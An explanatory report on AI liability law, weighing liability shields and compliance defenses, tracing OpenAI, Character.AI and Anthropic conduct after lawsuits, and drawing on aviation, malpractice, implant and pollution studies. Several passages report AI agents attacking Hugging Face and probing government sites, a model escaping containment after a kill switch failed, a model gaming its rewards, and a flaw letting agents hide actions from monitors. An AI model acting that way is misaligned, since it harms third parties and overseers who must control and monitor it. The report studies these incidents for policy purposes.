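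In a companion paper, Trout suggested that the government charge AI developers a fee based on their risk of causing a disaster. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and would reward answers that seemed honest and well considered. The probabilities would be as hard to estimate as they are for Weil's punitive damages, but the government would collect the money before a disaster, while the developer could still pay.

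Weil told Politico that scientists know fairly well which regulations prevent nuclear accidents, but have no such consensus about AI. He said that if the government covered the largest AI risks without comparable regulation, it would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested compulsory insurance as a more modest step.

The nuclear pool also spreads its costs over more than 90 reactors. If five frontier developers had to supply the same $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion. They could afford that more easily than a new competitor could.

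### Does certainty make developers safer?

The best case for a compliance defense is that a developer often can't tell what a jury will consider careful, so it may spend heavily on documents that look good in court and too little on safeguards. If the law named a $2 billion precaution and made any developer that took it immune, a developer facing $3 billion in expected damages would take it.

Suppose researchers then invent another safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the remaining risk from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent, a reduction worth $2 billion to society. An immune developer saves nothing by adopting it. Under ordinary negligence law, if courts recognized leaving it out as careless, a developer that did so could expect to pay $1.5 billion, so it would adopt the safeguard.

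AI rules can become outdated quickly. When OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document's main ideas were less than three years old. A regulator could update its rules more often, but immunity for following them would give developers a financial reason to lobby against every addition.

Immunity also gives developers more to gain from ambiguity in the rules. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could decide whether OpenAI pays a fine under SB 53, but with a shield like SB 3444, a similar dispute could decide whether the families of hundreds of victims get any compensation.

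Companies might disclose more if they had less to fear from lawsuits, but lawmakers could encourage disclosure without exempting companies from liability for harm. Federal law already keeps the conclusions of government air crash investigators out of damages suits, but victims can still sue the airline and use other evidence. A legislature could similarly stop plaintiffs from using an incident report as proof of fault if the developer filed it promptly.

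A presumption like Texas's is better than immunity. A regulator would write the rules, and they would expire unless it renewed them. A developer that followed them would start with an advantage in court but could lose it by hiding information or ignoring a danger the rules had missed. This gives companies less certainty than they want, because a jury could still decide the rules were out of date. But it leaves them a reason to adopt the next safeguard before a regulator requires it.

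## Have AI developers changed their conduct after being sued?

Yes, AI developers have changed their conduct in a few areas. Chatbot companies added protections for teenagers within weeks of suits by families, and worries about copyright claims changed how Anthropic obtained books. OpenAI also rebuilt the security of its internal tests in 2026, but it did most of that work before California sued. It's hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to these changes, because they usually coincided with bad publicity and official inquiries.

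### Separating a lawsuit from everything else

Researchers can't randomly choose which developers get sued, so the next best evidence that a suit changed a company's conduct is a change with a known date that followed the suit, addressed the harm it alleged, and went further than the company had already planned. It also helps to compare the company with a similar developer that wasn't sued. If both made the same change at the same time, something other than the suit probably explains it.

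Filing dates can mislead about whether a lawsuit caused a company to change its conduct. After being sued, a company may announce a feature it had already been building for months. It may also act before a suit because its lawyers expect one, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. Companies seldom admit that motive in public, so the evidence for it is mostly in internal documents.

### ChatGPT after the Raine suit

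Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. OpenAI took its main steps for teenagers over the next five weeks:

| Date in 2025 | Pressure on OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 4 | | Announced reminders to take breaks and work on detecting distress |
| August 25 | 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children | |
| August 26 | The Raines sued, and The New York Times published Adam's story | Listed safeguards it planned to improve |
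| September 2 | | Promised parental controls within a month |
| September 5 | California's and Delaware's attorneys general wrote to its board | |
| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven chatbot companies | |
| September 16 | Adam's father testified in the Senate | Announced software to predict whether a user is under 18 |
| September 29 | | Launched parental controls |

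Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the safeguards OpenAI listed on August 26 included better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. OpenAI can't have designed all of these in a day. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says the work had "already been underway", and its August 4 announcement partly supports this.

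Publicity is another explanation. According to Field (2025), OpenAI first responded to the Times story with little more than condolences, then published its plans after a backlash. The suit and the story came out on the same day, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. Meta, which the Raines weren't suing, also restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers around then, according to *OpenAI, Meta Vow to Fix AI Chatbots for Distressed Teens*. Meta was facing its own scandal over internal guidelines that had allowed romantic chats with children.

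California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more leverage than the Raines. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* reports that he met Altman in September and found him "authentically committed" to fixing the problems. Bonta added that OpenAI had another incentive because his office and Delaware's were reviewing its restructuring. The restructuring was worth far more to the company than the likely damages in one wrongful death case.

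The suit probably affected the timetable more than the basic plan. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, but didn't roll out age prediction until January 2026. A feature that would let users name an emergency contact took longer. OpenAI was exploring it in August 2025, and *An update on our mental health-related work*, which the company published after launching parental controls, still described a version for adults as coming "soon".

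There is little evidence on whether the changes prevented harm. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families", but that refers to use of the parental controls, not to injuries. The controls work only if a parent links an account to the teenager's. Melodi Dincer, a lawyer who helped prepare the Raines' complaint, called OpenAI's announcement "generic", according to The Express Tribune.

In October 2025, OpenAI said its latest model behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for an earlier version. But OpenAI designed the test, and better test results don't prove that fewer users came to harm.

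A study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, published in *Psychiatric Services* on the day the Raines sued, provides an outside baseline. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the chatbots generally refused to answer the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. Asking current models the same questions would show whether the answers have improved, and whether ChatGPT has improved more than its rivals.

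### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats

Character.AI eventually went much further than OpenAI by ending open-ended chats for everyone under 18.

| Date | Pressure on Character.AI | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued over her son's death | Added suicide-prevention messages and a notice after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sued, and Texas opened an investigation | Announced a separate model for teenagers and parental controls |
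| March 2025 | | Began sending parents reports on their children's use |
| May 2025 | A judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| September 2025 | More families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information | |
| October 13, 2025 | California passed a law on companion chatbots | |
| October 28, 2025 | Senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors | |
| October 29, 2025 | | Said it would end open-ended chats for minors by November 25 |

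The first two rounds of changes each came within days of a lawsuit and addressed the dangers the suit described. If this had happened only once, it would be weak evidence, but happening twice makes it more likely that the suits at least sped up the announcements.

It's harder to credit lawsuits alone with the ban. It came a year after Garcia sued, five months after the ruling in her favor, and one day after the Senate bill. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, and didn't mention the suits. The ban also went beyond California's new law, which requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks but doesn't ban the chats. That law is partly a liability rule, because it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

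The company's chief executive said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. The company already faced several suits over children, and giving up its business with minors may have been cheaper than defending more suits. A larger developer that earns more from teenagers might decide differently.

The ban probably reduces minors' exposure to the app, since teenagers whom Character.AI identifies as minors can no longer have the kind of conversation that Garcia blamed for her son's death. But teenagers can lie about their age or switch to another chatbot, so exposure to one app is a poor measure of how many children chatbots harm.

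### OpenAI's testing after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's changes in 2026 were more expensive, and the dates give less support to the idea that legal action caused them.

| Date in 2026 | Legal pressure on OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 21 | | Disclosed its role in the attack |
| August 3 | 15 states announced their letter | |
| August 7 | | Slowed the release of Astra |
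| August 18 | | Announced a two-week training pause and new security rules |
| August 24 | Alabama announced a subpoena | |
| August 26 | | Published its technical report |
| September 25 | | Paused training of its most capable models |
| September 30 | California served a subpoena | |
| October 1 | | Resumed training |
| November 16 | California sued | |

OpenAI says it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters immediately after the attack. It restored limited access fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. The initial stop was an emergency response, and OpenAI would have had good reason to do it even if nobody could sue.

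The two-week pause is harder to date because, as Seetharaman reported, OpenAI wouldn't say when it began. If it was over when OpenAI announced it on August 18, it must have started by August 4, one day after the states announced their letter, so the letter is very unlikely to have caused it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts OpenAI's first halt in July, before the letter.

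The September pause also followed technical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to an incident on September 20, when a research model exploited a gap in OpenAI's internet filtering and a kill switch failed. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, and announced the pause a few hours later. California's subpoena arrived one day before training resumed, so it didn't start the pause or noticeably prolong it. But Xinhua reports that Bonta also announced his investigation in September, so official attention may have contributed.

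OpenAI could have expected lawsuits from the moment it learned of the attack, and fear of them may have influenced everything it did afterwards. But there are many other possible explanations. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company's own framework called for a pause once a model reached the Critical threshold. According to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that didn't slow down just over a week before the August announcement. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public.

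Anthropic is a useful comparison because it made similar changes after its own incidents, even though the 15 states had addressed their letter to OpenAI. It had also slowed down before the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how in February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these steps and didn't mention legal action. So a developer can take expensive precautions without being sued over the problem, although Anthropic's lawyers could also see what was happening to OpenAI after July.

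Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is more than the $3.5 million California would get if a court counted each attacking agent as one violation, which suggests that OpenAI was worried about more than the fine.

Some of the new safeguards look useful. OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning in much of its training but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In later tests, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT.

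Those are the company's own tests, and it improved the monitor after studying this particular attack. The new model escape in September shows that the next failure may take a different route. Before resuming training, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had also found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

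OpenAI's security has clearly changed, and it has probably become harder for its agents to repeat the July attack. It is unclear whether total harm has fallen, especially since the models are also becoming more capable.

### Pirated books and a $1.5 billion settlement

Copyright offers better evidence that legal risk can change a developer's conduct, because a court case revealed the motive. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books by 2022. According to a June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. It then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

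The *Bartz* plaintiffs didn't sue until August 2024, so their suit can't have caused the switch. But in 2023 authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta over training on books, so Anthropic could see the risk. A study that compared only Anthropic's conduct before and after the *Bartz* suit would have missed the effect of those earlier suits.

Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use under copyright law allowed Anthropic to train on the books and to scan books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered past conduct and didn't require Anthropic to delete its models.

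Anthropic changed where it got its books because of the law, but it still trained on books. Developers have also paid publishers to license more material. Lawsuits don't fully explain these deals, since OpenAI signed one with the Associated Press in July 2023 and another with Axel Springer that December, two weeks before The New York Times sued it.

Copyright holders have advantages that people harmed by a chatbot usually lack. They don't have to prove a financial loss, because US law lets them claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work they registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For the 480,000 works in the Anthropic case, the total could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. File lists showed which books Anthropic had taken, and the judge let the authors sue as a group. Anthropic could also have obtained the books lawfully simply by buying them.

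Safety lawsuits have few of these features. A victim must prove that the model caused the injury, and the facts differ for each family. A developer that wants to avoid liability can't buy a safe version of the same model. The copyright settlement is therefore good evidence that these companies respond to large, predictable legal costs, but weak evidence that they respond as strongly to the uncertain costs of safety lawsuits.

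### Arbitration, blame and withheld records

Lawsuits can also lead companies to protect themselves in ways that don't protect anyone else. There is direct evidence of several such responses.

Character.AI tried to send one of the Texas families to arbitration, a private process without a jury that can keep evidence about a dangerous product out of public view. The mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company was relying on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. The arbitration clause was already in the company's terms, so Character.AI did not add it in response to the suit. OpenAI's terms have also included an arbitration clause since at least 2023.

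OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use. It also asked his family for a list of people who attended his memorial, along with photographs and eulogies, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. Defendants often look for other causes of a death, and Adam's friends may have known about his state of mind. Still, such requests can discourage other grieving families from suing.

The evidence on whether developers hand over records is mixed. According to Headwaters Wire, California says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged "constructively" with the state, and no court has decided who is right. In a copyright case, OpenAI fought an order to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million anonymized chat logs. It cited its users' privacy, a serious concern, but a judge upheld the order in January 2026.

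OpenAI has also published facts that hurt its defense. In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, it admitted that an internal team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the attack. It also said that its existing monitors hadn't been running on the tests involved. A plaintiff could use these admissions as clear evidence of a missed warning and an available precaution. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg. It would probably have disclosed less if its only aim were to avoid liability.

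There isn't good evidence that lawsuits have reduced internal research into harms. The reported breakup of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company denies, is a possible example, but TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock listing, not as a response to lawsuits. While defending the Raine case, OpenAI published an estimate that plaintiffs could easily use: about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

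OpenAI supported the Illinois liability shield after families had sued it over several deaths. The timing fits a defensive motive, but the company gave other reasons. It also later asked California to strengthen SB 53, so it hasn't always lobbied for weaker rules.

### What has moved, and what hasn't

The evidence that lawsuits mattered varies a lot with the kind of conduct:

| Conduct | Has it changed? | Evidence that lawsuits mattered |
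| --- | --- | --- |
| Where developers get books | Yes, at Anthropic | Strong; a court quoted the company's legal worries |
| Features for teenagers | Yes | Moderate; changes followed suits closely, but so did other pressure |
| Security of internal tests | Yes, substantially | Weak; most changes came before California sued |
| Release dates | Some delays | None beyond a general fear of liability |
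| Promises to stop training | Weaker than in 2023 | None |

Developers have become more cautious about releases, but the timing suggests they were responding to what they were learning about their models rather than to lawsuits. On September 28, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. California's subpoena came two days later. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had already been "deliberately more conservative" in releasing a version of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

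Anthropic announced its latest training delay 18 days after the four nonprofits sued. The suit may not have caused the delay, because Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September.

GPT-4o, the model at the center of the Raine case, is a better test because the family sued over the design of an existing product. OpenAI kept the model available to paying ChatGPT users for more than five months after the suit. When it withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day.

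## What does the record of other industries show?

In other industries, liability has changed what people do, but more liability hasn't reliably improved safety. Small planes had fewer accidents after Congress made their manufacturers harder to sue. Hospitals in five states recorded more preventable injuries after legislatures limited the damages patients could win. After patients sued a supplier of implant materials, patents for new implants fell sharply. These results differ largely because the laws put pressure on different people.

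Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that a law affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a group it didn't affect. If accidents fell by 15 percent among the planes a law covered and by 5 percent among other planes, the law's estimated effect is the difference of 10 percentage points. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the law, but they can't prove that they would have kept matching afterward.

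### Old planes

Before 1994, crash victims could sue a manufacturer over any small plane it had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended manufacturers' liability for planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the act, allowing for each plane's model and the gradual effects of age. In their main estimate, the end of manufacturers' liability cut a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11 percent. The standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 1 to 21 percent, so the effect could be large or close to nothing. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*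 (2013) gives the estimate in the final version of the study as 13.6 percent.

The result held up fairly well in other tests. When the economists pretended that Congress had passed the act in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should have. When they compared only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes, accidents fell by about 15 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the act had no effect.

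The likely explanation is that pilots and owners became more careful once they couldn't expect compensation from the manufacturer. They retired old planes sooner, flew less at night, and were more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts. The study can't show whether manufacturers became less careful, because nobody can redesign a plane that left the factory 18 years ago. It therefore provides good evidence about a product's users but almost none about the companies that design it.

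Liability can also affect safety by changing which products people use. Aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, conclude that this cut sales of new planes by 90 percent and left pilots flying older ones. They estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. The link between liability and lower sales is the weak point in their argument, because the deep recession and very high interest rates of the early 1980s would have hurt sales of expensive planes anyway.

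### Patients who can't sue, or can't win much

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages patients could win for pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states adopted such caps. In an earlier draft, they compared the five states with 26 that had no caps and put the increase at 10 to 15 percent. The increase was gradual, and they found no clear rise in deaths.

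Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed the draft for the online law journal Jotwell in 2015, found the result surprising because lawsuits put little financial pressure on individual doctors. Only about 2 percent of patients injured by a doctor's negligence sue. Insurance pays most successful claims, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on her own record. The study relied on hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and some other change in the five states could have caused the increase.

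The US military gives doctors more complete legal protection. Service members treated at military hospitals can't sue for malpractice, but their families can, and so can service members treated at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 to compare service members' care at military and civilian hospitals, using other patients to adjust for general differences between the two. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and service members began using civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

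Service members who couldn't sue their doctors received about 5 percent less inpatient care, measured by spending, and 22 percent less diagnostic testing than patients who could, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) calls the spending result "suggestive evidence" and reports no measurable harm to patients. The main doubt is whether the result applies outside the military, because military doctors are more likely to be on salary and service members are healthier than most patients.

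The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Frakes and Gruber's measures included deaths and readmissions, and Zabinski and Black found no clear rise in deaths either. Fear of lawsuits might therefore prevent some minor injuries and also lead doctors to order many tests that help nobody.

Reviews of the wider literature mostly find that malpractice liability has no effect on patients. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reports that most studies found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. Of the twelve studies that used measures such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA, objected that the review had pooled subtle legal changes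 with very different measures, such as insurance premiums, and that this might have hidden a real effect.

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026) and concluded that caps on damages generally don't make patients worse off. Zabinski and Black's result is one of a few exceptions. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio also acknowledge that a study can find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise, so even many such studies don't prove that caps are harmless.

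### Implants and new products

Medical implants show how a lawsuit against one company can change another company's research. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Only one jaw implant suit named DuPont in 1987, but 135 did in 1994. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by withdrawing from the implant market.

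Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where product failures could have reduced demand directly. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the comparison group, or about 0.56 fewer patents a year in each category than the 1.54 they would have expected. The result is statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The gap opened in 1990 and widened as more suppliers left.

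American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy materials from foreign suppliers more easily. This supports the idea that the loss of materials caused the decline. DuPont's own research on polymers didn't noticeably suffer, since implants were a tiny part of its business.

The drop in patents may not have left patients worse off, because some of the missing implants might have failed. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they didn't calculate how much harm patients avoided.

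When plaintiffs sue the maker itself, the effect looks more temporary. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting mass litigation over one type of device, its yearly chance of seeking approval for a new product of that type fell from roughly 37 percent to 22 percent. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and new products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after it ended. The company's patenting didn't slow, and its other product types were unaffected.

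Safety benefited too, since reports about devices introduced during and after the litigation were less likely to involve deaths or injuries. But the same underlying problem, such as a badly flawed device, might lead a company to redesign its products and also attract lawsuits. When the economists controlled for trends within very narrow types of technology, the estimated slowdown halved and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

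Some companies may wait to redesign a product because plaintiffs could present the new version as proof that the old one was defective. The usual rule against using later improvements as evidence doesn't remove that worry, because states differ in how far they apply it.

Across industries, moderate liability seems to encourage research, while extreme liability seems to discourage it. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that average liability costs raised manufacturers' research intensity by 15 percent, but very high costs reduced it. They compared large US companies in the 1980s, so the link might not be causal, since companies with complicated products may spend more on both research and insurance.

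Liability may have gone too far with contraceptives. In an encyclopedia entry, Viscusi cites a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report that found the United States was a decade behind Europe in developing new contraceptives, partly because of rising liability costs.

### Owners who can walk away

The best evidence on how companies behave when they can avoid paying for harm comes from pollution. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent relative to the comparison group, seemingly because they invested less in pollution control rather than because they produced more. The main limitation is that US plants report their own emissions, which can be inaccurate.

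Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to have financial backing for the damage they might leave behind, which made it harder to avoid liability through bankruptcy. Small companies' environmental records improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger companies with better records. This supports the theory behind compulsory insurance, although damage from an oil well is much easier to predict and price than damage from an AI agent.

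### Shields, and industries where regulation hides the effect

A liability exemption can revive a product that lawsuits have driven away. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they hadn't helped design or make the implant. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents recovered relative to those for other devices four to five years later, though they treat this as an illustration and not a precise estimate. The exemption was narrow, because patients could still sue the company that designed the implant.

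Vaccine makers received broader protection. Since a 1986 law, people who say a childhood vaccine injured them generally must go through a no-fault government program before they can sue. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that this policy and two others were together associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines, so the combined figure doesn't isolate the effect of the liability protection. It also measures research rather than safety, and federal officials review every vaccine whether or not its maker can be sued.

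Nuclear power is even less informative. American commercial reactors have always operated under the liability cap, which dates from 1957, so there are no uncapped ones to compare them with. Federal inspectors oversee all of them, and serious accidents are too rare for a reliable before-and-after comparison.

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Congress raised shipowners' liability and also required them to switch to double-hulled tankers. Spills in US waters later fell, but because the two changes came at once, it's impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

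### Why the results differ

Liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm. DuPont supplied material for jaw implants but didn't design them, so its main available precaution was to stop selling the material. Research on shared liability in medicine also supports this. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of several careless defendants. Some states have limited this so that each defendant pays something closer to its own share. Of nine findings on childbirth that Courtemanche and Garuccio counted, six showed better care after such limits and none showed worse, plausibly because a careless doctor could no longer leave a rich hospital to pay the doctor's share.

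Liability also depends on victims finding out what hurt them. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept 5.8 million reports of medical device problems out of its public database, mostly for administrative reasons. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but hidden ones didn't. A company whose failures stay hidden therefore faces less legal pressure, even if the damages would be high.

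The clarity of the legal standard may matter more than the size of the award. Many states once judged doctors by what other doctors in the area usually did, and 14 of them switched to a national standard between 1980 and 1998. NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* reports that Frakes and Jena found improvements on every measure in states where care had been poor, and no observable change where it had been good. They found no substantial effect from caps on damages. The states with poor care might have caught up anyway, but the result makes sense, since doctors can use a national standard to work out what to do differently, which they can't do with a larger award.

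Drivers have a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit, because they can be killed in a crash they cause. Insurance also covers much of what they would owe to others. These facts may explain why studies of no-fault car insurance, which limits lawsuits between drivers, have had mixed results. According to Engstrom, some researchers found more road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted it, while others found no effect in American states.

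### Which cases resemble frontier AI?

No industry matches frontier AI on every condition that seems to matter:

| Condition | Frontier AI | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can prevent the harm | The developer during its own tests; developer and users after release | Hospitals for tests; pilots for users |
| Can victims trace the harm? | Sometimes for a developer's own agents, rarely for downloaded models | Devices with public or hidden reports |
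| Is the legal standard clear? | No | Doctors before national standards |
| Can the company pay? | Yes for most accidents, no for a catastrophe | Subsidiaries whose parents can walk away |
| How fast does the product change? | Within months | None |

Hospitals are the best comparison for internal experiments like the one that reached Hugging Face, because in both cases the organization being sued controls the precautions and outsiders can do little to protect themselves. Lawsuits should affect developers more than doctors, because developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. But even Zabinski and Black found an increase of only 10 to 15 percent. If stronger liability prevented a similar share of the 80 losses of control that California alleges, about 70 would remain.

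Developers might also take defensive precautions that do little for safety, as doctors seem to do. Clearer standards would reduce that risk, so the research on national medical standards supports defining reasonable care for particular activities, such as testing AI agents that can hack.

The aircraft study applies better to businesses that use AI than to developers. A bank that expects the developer to pay for a coding agent's mistakes has less reason to check the agent's work. That is a reason to make careless users bear part of the loss, but not strangers whose computers an escaped agent attacks. Nelson and Drews's concern about old planes is also less pressing for AI, because a developer can move its customers to a new model much faster than pilots replace a plane.

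The DuPont case is more worrying for small companies that build products on frontier models. If a medical startup went bankrupt after its chatbot harmed patients, the patients would have good reason to sue the rich developer that supplied the model. A developer that earned little from medical customers might stop serving them. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen, since harms are hard to predict and many newer companies are small. The danger would be smaller if the law distinguished between a developer whose model was defective and one whose customer misused a sound model.

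AI companies probably won't wait as long as the device makers did to introduce new products. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, and it couldn't stay competitive if it froze its products for seven years. But AI develops so quickly that a court may rule on a model's safeguards years after the developer has replaced them. Fear of future lawsuits can change a developer's behavior sooner, as it did when Anthropic began buying books, but only if the developer knows roughly what it will be liable for.

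None of these studies observed a company whose fast-changing product could cause harm far beyond the company's assets. Vitek is the closest financial parallel, since it couldn't pay for the injuries its implants caused. But Galasso and Luo studied how other companies behaved after Vitek failed, not whether Vitek would have been more careful with more to lose. The pollution studies do measure care, and the direction of the effect they found probably holds for frontier developers. But the 5 to 9 percent figure is for routine factory emissions, so it is little help in estimating how large the effect would be for a rare AI disaster.
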